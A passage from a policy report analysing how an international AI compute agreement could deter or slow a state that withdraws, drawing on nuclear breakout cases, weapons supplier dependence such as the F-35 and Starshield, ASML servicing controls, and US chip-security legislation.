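The uranium estimate fell so far because most of the work of enrichment comes early. About 7 in every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium are uranium-235, the useful kind. Ignoring the uranium-235 lost along the way, centrifuges must remove roughly 810 of the other atoms to reach 3.67 per cent, the limit in the 2015 agreement. They must remove about 180 more to reach 60 per cent, and only about four more to get from there to 90 per cent. A state with a large stock at 60 per cent has therefore done nearly all the work needed to reach 90 per cent.

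Removing the cameras made estimates of this time less reliable, though it didn't shorten the time itself. The one-year figure assumed that Iran would use its declared plants, although the US government thought Iran was more likely to use secret ones. The cameras removed in 2022 included those in the workshops that could have supplied a secret plant.

### What would slow a state with AI chips

When North Korea expelled the inspectors, it had plutonium in its spent fuel but still had to extract it chemically, a step called reprocessing. To make more plutonium, it had to load fresh fuel into the reactor and run it. Then it had to build a working bomb. Its first nuclear test came nearly four years after the first seal was cut, though it may have had a usable device earlier, since it declared itself a nuclear power in 2005. Iran had almost finished enriching its uranium by 2025, but American analysts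 still thought it was months away from a weapon.

Chips need no enrichment or reprocessing, but a partly trained model may be the nearest equivalent to uranium enriched to 60 per cent. If an agreement allowed training up to 10^25 operations, a state could legally stop at 9 × 10^24, save the model and resume training after it left the agreement. With 100,000 H100s, it would then cross the limit in about seven hours, compared with three days from scratch. Inspectors would therefore have to watch models just below the limit as well as those above it.

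Besides chips, a state needs data, electricity, working software and people who know how to train large models. That expertise resembles the skill of building a warhead, and a country without it might be slow even with plenty of chips. The need for this expertise would do little to delay the US or China, whose companies already train such models.

The 2015 agreement created a year of breakout time by limiting Iran's centrifuges and capping its uranium stock at 300 kilograms. Cameras helped to show that Iran was keeping to those limits. An AI agreement that installed monitoring equipment but left each member with a million unlocked chips would have an equivalent of the cameras but not of the limits. To create a comparable delay, it would have to cap the number of chips, keep many of them abroad or fit them with locks that still work after a state has left.

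### Whether early warning is enough

Supporters of monitoring can fairly reply that it is meant to give other governments the time and evidence to apply pressure, not to stop anyone by itself. The North Korean crisis of 1993–94 supports this view. Inspectors found a mismatch in North Korea's plutonium declaration, the IAEA took it to the Security Council, and the negotiations that followed kept the country's reactor idle for eight years.

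The same equipment worked just as well in 2002. Inspectors saw the seals cut, and the IAEA (2002) publicly warned about the spent fuel the same day. But the Security Council took 109 days from the first cut seal to express concern, and it imposed sanctions only after the bomb test. Some of the pressure on North Korea came before the seals were cut, so it could not have been a response to the cutting. North Korea said it was ending the freeze because it had lost its fuel oil.

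Iran is a better case for early warning, because it faced years of sanctions and negotiation and has not built a bomb. But a US intelligence assessment in 2025 found that its leader had not restarted the weapons programme halted in 2003, so Iran's own choice may explain this as much as the pressure does. The later use of force raised the American estimate of how long Iran would need to build a bomb from nine months to a year, and left the IAEA unable to account for the uranium. In June 2026 the IAEA's board demanded access but still did not refer Iran to the Security Council, according to Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation and access to nuclear sites* (2026).

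The removal of equipment is also hard to interpret. North Korea cut the seals and later built a bomb, while Iran removed cameras in response to a censure, apparently to pressure the governments behind it. Both acts showed immediately that monitoring had failed, but not what the state would do next. Governments had months or years to find out. If the remaining parties to an AI agreement took 109 days just to express concern, 100,000 H100s could perform almost 4 × 10^26 operations in that time, nearly 40 times the EU's threshold.

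Agreeing on the response in advance might save some of that time. However, the IAEA's rules already required its board to report North Korea's violations to the Security Council, and the referral still came 53 days after the first seal was cut. The expiry of a chip licence would start to take effect without such a vote, provided that whoever signs the renewals was willing to stop signing them.

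## Exported weapons that depend on their supplier

A country that exports weapons can often stop them from working, whereas nuclear inspectors can only watch a plant. Modern weapons need parts, software and data throughout their service, and many buyers get these from the country that sold them the weapons. This is called *supplier dependence*. The supplier only has to stop helping, without the command or hidden mechanism that a kill switch requires. The effects may take anywhere from hours to decades, depending on what the buyer was still receiving.

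### The F-35 and the alleged kill switch

Twenty countries have signed up to the F-35, a stealth fighter built by the American company Lockheed Martin. After the United States suspended military aid and intelligence to Ukraine in March 2025, newspapers across Europe began to ask whether it could also disable its allies' F-35s remotely.

In *You Don’t Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s*, the defence news site TWZ found no evidence of a kill switch in the aircraft. It cited Belgium's chief of defence, who said he had "no indication that this is possible", and the Swiss defence ministry, which said more firmly that nobody could block the aircraft by interfering with its electronics from outside. On March 18 the Pentagon office that runs the F-35 programme said, "There is no kill switch", according to Lockheed Martin's *There Is No Kill Switch*.

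These denials come from the seller and from governments that had chosen the aircraft, so they aren't independent. But a hidden switch would also be a strange risk for the US to take, since it flies the F-35 itself and an enemy who discovered the switch might be able to ground American jets too. The buyers can't easily check whether one exists, because the US controls the core source code.

### What the aircraft needs from the United States

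The F-35's dependence on American support is much better documented. Lockheed Martin and the engine maker, Pratt & Whitney, keep key technical data to themselves and so control most maintenance. Many of the electronics boxes come sealed, and foreign air forces must send them to approved facilities for repair. Even the US military often runs short of parts, and TWZ thinks that getting them from other sources, including smugglers, would be extremely difficult.

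The jets also rely on a computer network called ALIS, which the US is gradually replacing with ODIN. The network manages spare parts, delivers software updates and loads *mission data files* before a flight. These files contain information about enemy radars and air defences, which the aircraft uses to recognise threats and choose a route where it is hard to detect. Specialists in the United States prepare the files, and the foreign governments that pay for this work are not allowed to run independent tests outside the country. Britain asked for its own laboratory, and the US refused in 2009, according to the defence analyst Bill Sweetman.

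An F-35 can take off without fresh mission data, but its information becomes less accurate whenever an enemy moves or modifies a radar, which makes the pilot more likely to be shot down.

Israel is the only buyer known to have negotiated a way around most of this dependence. It is allowed to operate its F-35s outside the American network, install its own software and do major maintenance itself, although it still needs parts from abroad. Other buyers have won smaller concessions, such as firewalls that stop some of their data from reaching the US.

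### How soon a cut-off fleet would fail

Nobody has yet cut off an F-35 fleet in service. The nearest case is Turkey, which the US expelled from the programme in 2019, mainly because it had bought Russian air defence missiles. Turkey never received the jets it had paid for, so its case can't show how quickly they would have deteriorated. Turkey has since flown its own stealth fighter, the Kaan.

TWZ expects that a fleet without American support would "quickly start to become unusable", but gives no figure. As a rough illustration, suppose an air force has 24 flyable F-35s, and each month a tenth of those still flying break down and need a part that nobody in the country can supply. Half would be left after about seven months, and seven jets after a year. If the air force had large stocks of spares and stripped grounded jets for more, it might limit the loss to 3 per cent a month. Half the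 fleet would then still be flying after almost two years.

Both rates are guesses, and an air force could keep its jets usable for longer by flying them less. Still, the rates suggest that the number of usable jets would fall over months or years, while the mission data could become dangerously outdated much sooner in a war.

### Reviews and "jailbreaking"

Two American allies said in March 2025 that they were reconsidering their future fighter needs (Breaking Defense, 2025). Canada was among the countries having second thoughts, according to Fortune's *Trump's trade war could claim a new victim* (2025). Its fighter purchase was under review again in early 2026.

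Alternatives to the F-35 are scarce. Justin Bronk, an air power specialist at the British think tank RUSI, estimated that Britain would need a decade and vast investment to build a credible force without it. *Purchases of US-made fighter jets highlight Europe's defense autonomy dilemma* (2026), a commentary from China Military Online, reports that European countries have continued to take delivery, though the outlet has an obvious interest in portraying Europe as dependent. *Two F-35 partners threatened to quit the program. Here's why they didn't* (Insinna, 2019) describes US Defense Department documents about two partner countries that had threatened to pull out and then stayed.

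The Dutch state secretary for defence, Gijs Tuinman, suggested another way to escape this dependence in a podcast released on February 14, 2026. *F-35 Software Could Be Jailbreaked Like An iPhone* (Trevithick, 2026) quotes him, in machine translation, as saying, "You can jailbreak an F-35 just like an iPhone." Jailbreaking a phone removes the maker's restrictions so that it accepts other software. Tuinman didn't explain how anyone would do this to a fighter, and he may have been speaking loosely. He also said that an F-35 without updates would still be better than other fighters.

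The Netherlands has a lot at stake because the F-35 is now its only fighter (The Aviationist, *Dutch Defence Secretary Boldly Claims F-35 Software Could Be ‘Jailbroken’*, 2026). Two members of parliament asked the government what it would cost the country if the Americans stopped supplying parts and maintenance in response. Tuinman's successor, Boswijk, replied on March 17 that he would not speculate. He said Tuinman had been discussing a very unlikely situation and had not called for breaking the F-35 agreements (Boswijk, *Beantwoording schriftelijke vragen van de leden Boon en Wilders*, 2026).

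Trevithick doubts that jailbreaking the jets would help much. The Dutch would still have to produce their own mission data, and altering the software might lead the supplier to cut off spare parts, which would soon ground the jets.

### Iran's F-14s

Iran has shown how long a determined air force can keep aircraft flying without their supplier. In the 1970s it was a close American ally and bought the F-14 Tomcat, then one of the most advanced fighters in the world. According to 19FortyFive's *79 F-14 Tomcats Delivered to Iran in 1979*, Iran had received 79 of them when the 1979 revolution ended the alliance and American support.

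Iran flew its F-14s through its war with Iraq in the 1980s and for decades afterwards. Its engineers took parts from retired jets, reverse-engineered others and did the maintenance themselves, according to Air Data News' *Israeli strikes destroy Iranian F-14 Tomcat fighters at Isfahan Air Base*. Iran also obtained parts through smugglers. After the US Navy retired its own F-14s in 2006, the Pentagon stopped selling surplus F-14 parts and began shredding old airframes to keep them from Iran.

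An estimated 15 to 20 F-14 airframes remained at the air base in Isfahan by early 2026, according to *Iran F-14 Fleet Update* (2026). If these were the whole surviving fleet, Iran had lost about 3 per cent of its F-14s a year since 1979, including losses in combat and accidents.

Far fewer could fly. Sandboxx's *Israel wipes out Iranian F-14 Tomcats on the airstrip* noted that public sightings in 2025 could have meant several working aircraft or a single one that Iran kept for show. According to Flying's *Pair of F-14s Destroyed in Israeli Attack*, two F-14s that Israel destroyed on the ground that June were probably not airworthy. Those that did fly had become outdated because Iran could not give them the upgrades that the manufacturer would have supplied.

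Israel announced on March 8, 2026 that it had destroyed the F-14s at Isfahan. The next month, a US Senate committee approved a bill to let one retired American F-14 fly again. Jennings, in *US ‘Maverick Act' hints at final destruction of Iran's Tomcat fleet*, took the bill as a sign that Iran had no F-14s left. If Jennings is right, bombing destroyed what remained of the fleet. Going 47 years without American support had weakened it but never completely grounded it.

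An F-35 fleet cut off from its supplier would fare worse than Iran's F-14s did. The F-14 dates from a time when aircraft depended much less on software and outside data, and Iran began with dozens of nearly new jets that it could strip for parts.

### Ukraine without American intelligence

A cut-off works much faster when the supplier provides information. On March 3, 2025, three days after President Trump and President Zelensky quarrelled in the White House, the US paused military aid to Ukraine. By March 5 it had also stopped sharing intelligence. Cook (2026) writes in *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* that the White House was trying to force progress in peace talks.

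The two measures took effect at different speeds. Ukraine could keep firing the ammunition it had, and Western officials thought its stocks might last until the summer. But it couldn't stockpile warnings of future missile attacks or the current positions of Russian units, so within days its forces lost help with air defence and with choosing distant targets.

Ukraine was also losing ground in Kursk, a Russian region its troops had entered in August 2024. Russian forces retook Sudzha, the main town Ukraine held there, by about March 13. The timing suggests the pause may have helped them, but they had been attacking Ukrainian supply routes for weeks beforehand, so it is hard to separate the two causes.

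The US lifted both pauses on March 11, after Ukraine agreed in talks in Saudi Arabia to a proposed 30-day ceasefire. France had kept supplying its own intelligence in the meantime. The pause had lasted just over a week, too short to show whether Ukraine's European allies could have replaced what it lost.

### A speed limit on Ukraine's drones

In October 2026 Ukraine faced something much closer to a kill switch. Its forces guide many of their drones through Starshield, a military version of SpaceX's Starlink satellite internet service. Overnight and without warning, terminals began losing their connection when they moved too fast, and troops had to cancel missions, according to The Record's *Ukraine says Elon Musk's Starshield service restored after restrictions disrupted drone missions*. The limit soon settled at about 160 kilometres an hour, half the usual speed of some of Ukraine's most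 common drones.

Ukraine's defence ministry reported on October 24 that drones were again holding a connection above 400 kilometres an hour (Ravid, 2026, *Speed restrictions on Musk's Starlink lifted in Ukraine, defense ministry says*). The problem returned in November. A Ukrainian official said that every Starshield mission was failing by the third day of the new speed cap, while SpaceX said that nothing had changed (Katola, 2026, *100% of Starshield missions were failing by day three*). Two military sources later said that the limit applied only over Russian-occupied territory, where it had caused heavy drone losses (Myronyshena, 2026, *Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories*).

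Zelensky said the limit also kept Ukraine's interceptors from catching Russia's jet-powered drones, which were hitting electrical substations. That is hard to reconcile with a limit that stops at the edge of occupied territory, unless the interceptors were operating there or other restrictions also applied. One Ukrainian corps commander said the October changes had affected military operations only briefly and had done more harm to civilians.

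Public accounts still differ on who gave the order. Reuters' sources traced it to the White House (Banco and Slattery, 2026, *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*). Trump denied that the White House was involved. Musk acknowledged on October 24 that SpaceX had throttled Starlink (CBS News, *Ukraine says Starlink speeds restored as Elon Musk admits SpaceX throttled service*), but he had earlier said that the use of Starshield was up to the US government. Zelensky suspected retaliation for Ukraine's strikes on Russian oil refineries.

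### Speed, reversal and workarounds

| Case | Time until serious effects | Could the supplier reverse it? | The user's workarounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-35 without American support (hypothetical) | Probably months; sooner for mission data | Yes, but jets stripped for parts would need rebuilding | Stocks of spares, less flying, perhaps altered software |
| Iran's F-14s from 1979 | Years to decades | Yes, but the US never resumed support | Cannibalised, copied and smuggled parts |
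| US intelligence for Ukraine, March 2025 | Days | Yes, within about a week | Intelligence from other allies |
| US arms for Ukraine, March 2025 | Months, had the pause lasted | Yes, within about a week | Existing stocks |
| Starshield speed limits, 2026 | Hours to days | Yes, and the limits later returned | Slower flights and other air defences |

The cut-offs that worked fastest were also the easiest to reverse, because the supplier was withholding a continuous service and could resume it. That makes them attractive for applying pressure in a quarrel. But restoring the service doesn't undo what happened in the meantime, such as lost ground or damaged power stations.

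### Chips need less from their makers

An AI chip has no engine to overhaul and needs no update when an enemy moves a radar. A state that left an AI agreement could therefore keep using ordinary chips for a long time without the manufacturer's help.

The frequent interruptions to Meta's training of Llama 3 give a rough upper limit on how fast chips wear out. Many had causes other than a broken chip. Even if every interruption had permanently destroyed one, and failures had continued at the same rate with no replacements, half the chips would still have been working after three and a half years. By then they would be approaching the end of their useful life.

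A large data centre can also supply its own spare parts, since its chips are mostly identical and technicians can swap them. Pumps, fans and power equipment wear out, but many companies make them. Updates to the chips' software would stop, but the installed versions could still be used to train models. Refusing service would therefore do little to hinder a departing party during the weeks or months when the remaining parties would most need a delay. Chipmaking machines, which have many moving parts, depend far more on service.

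Jailbreaking would also be much more useful on a chip. An F-35 with cracked software still needs American parts, but a chip needs almost nothing else once its owner has defeated the licence check.

An operating licence would make a chip artificially dependent on outside permission, much as Ukraine's drones depend on a satellite link. The remaining parties could then cut off a leaving state within days. But a locked chip already contains all the circuits it needs to compute, so the state would only have to break the lock. Ukraine has no similar option, because a Starshield terminal is useless without SpaceX's satellites and Ukraine can't build and launch a replacement network in a few weeks. Chips that a state rents in a foreign data centre are closer to the Starshield case, because the state has no hardware to attack.

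Iran still got some use out of its old fighters after four decades, but if a state took many years to bypass the locks on its chips, the chips would be obsolete by then.

The dispute over who slowed Ukraine's drones is also relevant to how a licensing scheme should work. A member whose chips suddenly slowed would need to know whether the cause was a technical fault, a company's decision or a hostile act by another government. The parties could require each keyholder to publish a signed record of every licence it refuses, with its reasons for refusing. This would make it harder for a government to deny abusing its key, though it would not prevent the abuse.

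## ASML's chipmaking machines

A state that leaves an AI agreement will eventually need new chips, and chipmaking machines need far more outside help than chips do. The most important of these machines come from the Dutch company ASML. They do *lithography*, which uses light to print circuit patterns onto silicon discs called wafers.

### What an EUV machine does

Printing the finest chip patterns requires an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine. Inside it, a laser hits 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second and turns each into plasma, which gives off light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Almost every material absorbs this light, including air and glass, so the machine works in a vacuum and steers the light with mirrors instead of lenses. The mirrors bounce it off a plate that carries the pattern and onto the wafer. McGuire (2025), in *Protecting the Foundation*, told the US Congress that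 if such a mirror were as large as the Earth, its tallest flaw would be under two centimetres high.

Older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use lenses and a longer wavelength, 193 nanometres. The best of them, called immersion machines, sharpen the pattern with a layer of water between the lens and the wafer. *The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026) explains that a chipmaker can print fairly advanced chips on these machines by exposing the same layer several times, though this is slower and spoils more chips.

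The Japanese companies Nikon and Canon also sell DUV machines, but only ASML makes EUV machines. Each EUV machine has over 100,000 parts and costs $150–400 million. According to ASML's *Strategic report*, the company has about 5,100 suppliers, some of which are its only source of a key component, and it spent €4.7 billion on research and development in 2025. Engineers with the right skills rarely come from other industries, so ASML trains its own. A rival would have to build a similar supply network and train a workforce, as well as develop the machine itself.

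The same complexity makes the machines hard to keep running. Stray tin dirties the mirror that collects the light, and small misalignments ruin wafers. Evertiq's *ASML* describes "a small army of technicians" around each EUV machine. DUV machines are less demanding, but Fedasiuk and Torres report that even these need specialised maintenance about every six months.

### The reported kill switch in Taiwan

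On May 21, 2024, Bloomberg reported that ASML and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC had ways to disable TSMC's most advanced machines if China invaded Taiwan, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter (*ASML, TSMC Can Disable Chip Machines If China Invades Taiwan*, Bloomberg Law, 2024). They said American officials had privately raised the danger with the Dutch and Taiwanese governments, and that ASML had reassured officials that it could disable the machines remotely.

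Neither company confirmed this. Wccftech's *U.S. Assured Of Remote Kill Switch For Advanced Chip Making Machines* reports that everyone Bloomberg contacted refused to comment, ignored the request or was unavailable. Public accounts don't explain how the shut-off works, whether it causes lasting damage, or whether engineers who held the machine could undo it. The evidence is still better than the evidence for a kill switch in the F-35, which the Pentagon flatly denied.

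Evertiq doubts that ASML would need the shut-off, because its technicians would probably leave Taiwan during an invasion and the machines would stop without them. An invader would also be seizing unfamiliar equipment during a war. A state leaving an AI agreement, however, would already have the machines in its own factories, with experienced local staff and perhaps a year to prepare. It could disconnect the machines from outside networks before announcing its exit. That would block a remote shut-off command but would not replace ASML's technicians or the spare parts.

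### Limits on servicing China's machines

The Netherlands has never let ASML sell EUV machines to China, so the argument over servicing is about DUV machines. China relies on 343 of them for advanced chipmaking, according to *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions* (Chiu, 2026).

The US acted first, introducing rules in October 2022 that bar Americans from servicing any equipment at advanced chip factories in China. American toolmakers then stopped visits and remote support there. The rules also apply to Americans who work for ASML, but not to their Dutch colleagues.

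In September 2023 the Netherlands began to require an export licence for ASML's better immersion machines, starting with the NXT:2000 series. A month later the US claimed control over two older models, the 1970i and 1980i, because they contain some American parts. Dutch members of parliament asked what this meant for their country's sovereignty, according to XM's *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US*. In September 2024 the Netherlands began to require its own licence for both models.

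The licence requirement also covers spare parts and software updates for restricted machines that customers in China already own, according to the foreign ministry in AJOT's *ASML needs licence to service some equipment in China, Dutch government says*. The Dutch government told parliament that the requirement covers specially designed parts, software and technology. Older generic parts can fall outside the rules, as ASML told the broadcaster Nieuwsuur (2025) when the programme asked about a list of parts.

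A licence requirement does not stop service if the government keeps granting licences. *ASML faces more restrictions in China as Dutch government gives in* (van Gerven, 2024) reports that in August 2024 Bloomberg's sources expected the Dutch government to let some of ASML's service licences lapse at the end of that year. But in November 2025 McGuire testified that foreign toolmakers still had staff on site at advanced Chinese factories, including those of Huawei and SMIC, China's leading chipmaker.

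McGuire proposed that the US require anyone, of any nationality, to get a US licence before servicing machines in those factories. In April 2026 a bipartisan group of senators introduced a bill with a similar aim, the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026). Its definition of servicing includes remote diagnosis, software updates, training and advice on good maintenance practice. Allies would have 150 days to ban such work at advanced Chinese factories, with one possible extension of up to 90 days. If they didn't, the US would impose the ban on their companies, on the grounds that the companies' machines contain American technology.

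The bill's supporters hope to attach it to the annual defence bill in December 2026. Quell (2026) reports in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* that the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to". The prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise", according to People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). If the bill becomes law, the Dutch government plans to ask Washington not to enforce it and to consider European countermeasures, according to Ma (2026), in *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*.

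### Did output fall when service stopped?

No country has withdrawn all foreign service from a working advanced chip factory, so the evidence is indirect. The nearest case is Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese memory-chip company that the US cut off from American equipment in 2018. McGuire says it nearly went out of business. But Jinhua had not begun mass production, and a company that can't finish its first factory is in a much weaker position than one with years of experience.

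SMIC's most advanced factory, however, lost all American tools and support, yet it kept running, expanded and wasted fewer chips. McGuire says this was because Dutch and Japanese companies kept supplying and maintaining its equipment. He thinks China probably couldn't keep its DUV machines running without ASML, and that its advanced production would then degrade. His forecast is plausible, but he wants the restrictions, and SMIC's record shows only that a partial cut-off can fail.

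China has been preparing for a fuller cutoff from ASML's machines. It bought about 90 immersion machines in 2024, compared with 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022, which gives it spare machines and a source of parts. Its engineers have reportedly written their own software to make older ASML machines print more advanced chips. A Chinese-built immersion machine may reach customers by the end of 2026, but Chiu says the new tools aren't ready for production. China also has an EUV prototype, which reportedly won't be commercially viable before 2030, according to CNAS's *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025).

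In June 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told ASML that one of its EUV machines might be operating in China. ASML denied it (Gore-Langton 2026, *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*). If a machine were operating there, it would suggest that Chinese engineers can run even the most demanding machines without ASML's help.

In *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*, Zhang (2026) reports that ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues the MATCH Act would push China to develop competing machines faster. ASML has an obvious interest in that argument. Chiu argues instead that continued servicing speeds up China's progress. Both arguments could be right, because engineers can learn from foreign technicians during service visits, and a government will spend more on substitutes once those technicians have gone.

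### When chip output would fall

Disabling a chipmaking machine limits how much computing power a state can add but, unlike disabling chips, does not reduce the computing power it already has.

Suppose a state has one million H100-equivalents and its factories make another 50,000 a month. It leaves the agreement, and foreign servicing of its ASML machines ends that day. If each machine stopped when its next six-monthly service was due, and those dates were evenly spread, a sixth of the machines would stop each month. Local engineers would probably do better. They might lose only 5 per cent, or 2 per cent, of the remaining machines each month, though both rates are guesses.

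| What happens to the machines | Output falls by half after | New chips in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| A remote command stops them all on the first day | Days or weeks | Only those almost finished |
| Each stops when its next service is due | 3 months | 150,000 |
| 5 per cent of those still working fail each month | 13–14 months | About 450,000 |
| 2 per cent of those still working fail each month | Almost 3 years | About 530,000 |
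| Service continues | No fall | 600,000 |

Factories would keep finishing chips for a little longer than the table implies. An advanced chip spends around three months in a factory and goes through more than 80 lithography steps, so managers could reserve their remaining machines for nearly complete wafers.

In every row, the state ends the year with at least as many chips as it had when it left, apart from ordinary breakdowns. Whatever happened to the factories, its original million chips could still pass the EU's threshold within hours and perform 10^28 operations in around 290 days. Performing 10^29 would take them almost eight years, and most would have worn out by then. A service cut-off therefore delays a state only if its goal requires far more computing than its existing chips can provide.

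A state that left the agreement could still lose a longer race. If the remaining parties' computing power doubled every ten months, in line with one estimate for Nvidia's chips, they would have eight times as much after two and a half years. If the state started level with them and made only 150,000 more chips, it would then have about a seventh as much as they did.

### Using the lever in a treaty

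A treaty could make servicing of ASML's machines a benefit of membership, with service licences that lapse when a member gives notice. This would partly address MIRI's concern that a country could join, build a chip industry and then leave. The country would keep its factories, but the machines in them would slowly wear out without servicing. This approach would require no new chip designs or built-in locks, and the Netherlands already has a licensing system.

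The threat of losing service can deter a state from leaving only if the state is still receiving service at that point. If the MATCH Act passed and worked, China would have no foreign service left to lose at its most advanced factories, and a treaty would have to restore the service before anyone could threaten to withdraw it. A long notice period also weakens the threat, because a member that had to give 12 months' notice could stockpile spare parts during that time unless the treaty capped its stocks. The MATCH Act addresses a similar risk by requiring officials who extend its deadline to report what they are doing to prevent stockpiling in the meantime.

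Several governments would share control over the supply of chipmaking tools. Besides lithography machines, a factory needs machines that etch, deposit and inspect layers of material. Five companies sell 80 to 85 per cent of the world's chipmaking equipment: three American firms, ASML, and Japan's Tokyo Electron. A country can cut off a factory by itself if it is the only one that makes an essential tool, but otherwise a foreign competitor can fill the gap. After the US restricted its own toolmakers, the revenue of ASML and Tokyo Electron from the affected Chinese customers more than tripled between 2022 and 2024.

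Bradford, Li and Waxman (2025) describe ASML's machines as a source of great leverage for Europe, but using that leverage would be expensive. China provided 36 per cent of ASML's sales in 2024 and 29 per cent in 2025, and ASML expects about 20 per cent in 2026. *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026) reports a JPMorgan estimate that the proposed American controls could reduce the company's 2028 revenue by 10 per cent. China can also retaliate. In 2025 it announced limits on exports of rare earths, which ASML needs for the magnets in its machines, but then suspended them for a year in a trade deal with the US.

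### If the United States left

The United States would be much harder to restrain this way. Intel and TSMC both use EUV machines at American factories, and ASML could stop servicing them. But ASML's light sources come from Cymer, a California company, and McGuire says the advanced tools of ASML and Tokyo Electron need components that only American firms make. Washington could respond by withholding those parts, which might leave ASML unable to build new machines or maintain the ones in Taiwan and South Korea. Washington could also stop supporting the Dutch F-35s.

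The remaining parties would do better to embargo the chips themselves, since TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI processors in Taiwan. An embargo would cut American supply within weeks. But Taiwan would have to agree, and it relies on the United States for weapons. Even if it did agree, American companies would keep the chips they already had, probably the world's largest stock.

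## Nvidia's chips in China and the sovereignty objection

A chip lock that works even against the chip's owner gives foreigners some control over a country's computers. No government has yet had to decide whether to accept such a lock. The closest case is a dispute between China and the American chipmaker Nvidia that began in July 2025, although nobody has shown that Nvidia's chips contained the control China objected to.

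### The H20 summons

The H20 is a weakened AI chip that Nvidia designed for China to comply with American export controls. The US government halted its sale in April 2025, then told Nvidia in July that sales could resume. On July 31 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain suspected backdoors in the chip and supply documents.

The regulator noted that American lawmakers wanted tracking features in exported chips, and that American AI experts had said Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It published no evidence that the H20 had either capability. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* also links the Chinese suspicions to the Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress that would require exporters to check where their AI chips end up.

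Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, answered in a blog post on August 5. He denied that the company's chips had backdoors, kill switches or spyware, and argued that nobody should add them. He wrote that a built-in control is a weakness that hackers can find, and gave the example of the Clipper chip, a 1990s American encryption device that let officials recover users' keys. Researchers found flaws in it and few people bought it. Reber accepted features such as remotely wiping a lost phone, because the phone's owner decides whether to use them.

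Much of this applies only to secret controls. The parties to a treaty would announce their lock and could inspect its design. But Reber's point about the owner's choice applies to any lock meant to make leaving harder, because a state that could turn off the lock could do so on the day it left.

### What China told its buyers

Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the H20, especially for government work, according to press reports in August 2025. In September the *Financial Times* reported that the internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China. Reuters reported in November that the government had told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips and to remove foreign ones from projects less than 30 per cent complete. China published few of these instructions, so their exact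 terms are uncertain.

Fear of foreign control is only one possible reason Beijing discouraged purchases of Nvidia's chips. China also wanted customers for its own chipmakers and was bargaining with Washington over trade. Chinese leaders reportedly also took offence when the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. These reasons might have been enough even if Beijing had believed Nvidia's denial.

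Chinese companies seem to have worried less. At a US Senate hearing on December 3, 2026, the chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports that Chinese developers were using advanced American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). A company that rents a chip in Malaysia depends on foreigners far more than one that owns an H20 in Shanghai, because the chip's owner can cut it off in seconds. Nvidia has stopped selling the more powerful H200 in China under licence, but it still earned $2.4 billion there in its latest quarter from less advanced chips (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Companies were willing to accept a good deal of dependence to get better chips, but governments would be the ones signing an AI agreement.

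### The Chip Security Act

The American bill that alarmed the Chinese regulator is milder than a licensing lock. Under the version the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026, exported AI chips would need a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted them. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) lists on-site audits, legal attestations by companies and location trackers among the possibilities.

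Transformer points out that the bill does not require a kill switch. The Commerce Department might learn that a chip had reached a forbidden country, but the chip would keep working there. In the terms used for AI agreements, the bill is verification-based.

Its deadlines have become longer. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a campaigner without legal training, compared the March 2026 text with the original of May 2025:

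| Requirement | May 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exported chips must have a basic mechanism | Within 180 days of enactment | Within one year |
| A rule on reporting tampering or diversion | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| Assessment of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years |
| Stronger mechanisms, if found appropriate | Commerce must require them | Commerce may require them, within two more years |

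If the March text became law in December 2026, stronger mechanisms might not be required until the end of 2030. Rehman also objects that the text calls for "periodic" audits rather than random ones, which would give a smuggler time to move chips back before the auditors arrived. The bill would let the Commerce Department record the location and user of every exported advanced chip, but would not require it to. Such a record would be a useful start for the chip register an AI treaty would need.

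The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to none (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*). The committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) gives chip smuggling to the Chinese military as the main reason for the bill. In July 2026 senators prepared to add it to the annual defence bill, along with the MATCH Act on chipmaking machines and the AI Overwatch Act, which would restrict chip sales. China's embassy told Washington to stop "weaponising" trade and technology (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

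Scott endorsed the chip bills for the first time on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal writes that Scott's approval was the last the package needed before congressional leaders could release it. The Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips comparable to Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. Negotiators softened the MATCH Act so that ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China, instead of facing an outright ban. None of the three bills was law by December 4, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

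### Whether Nvidia can track its chips

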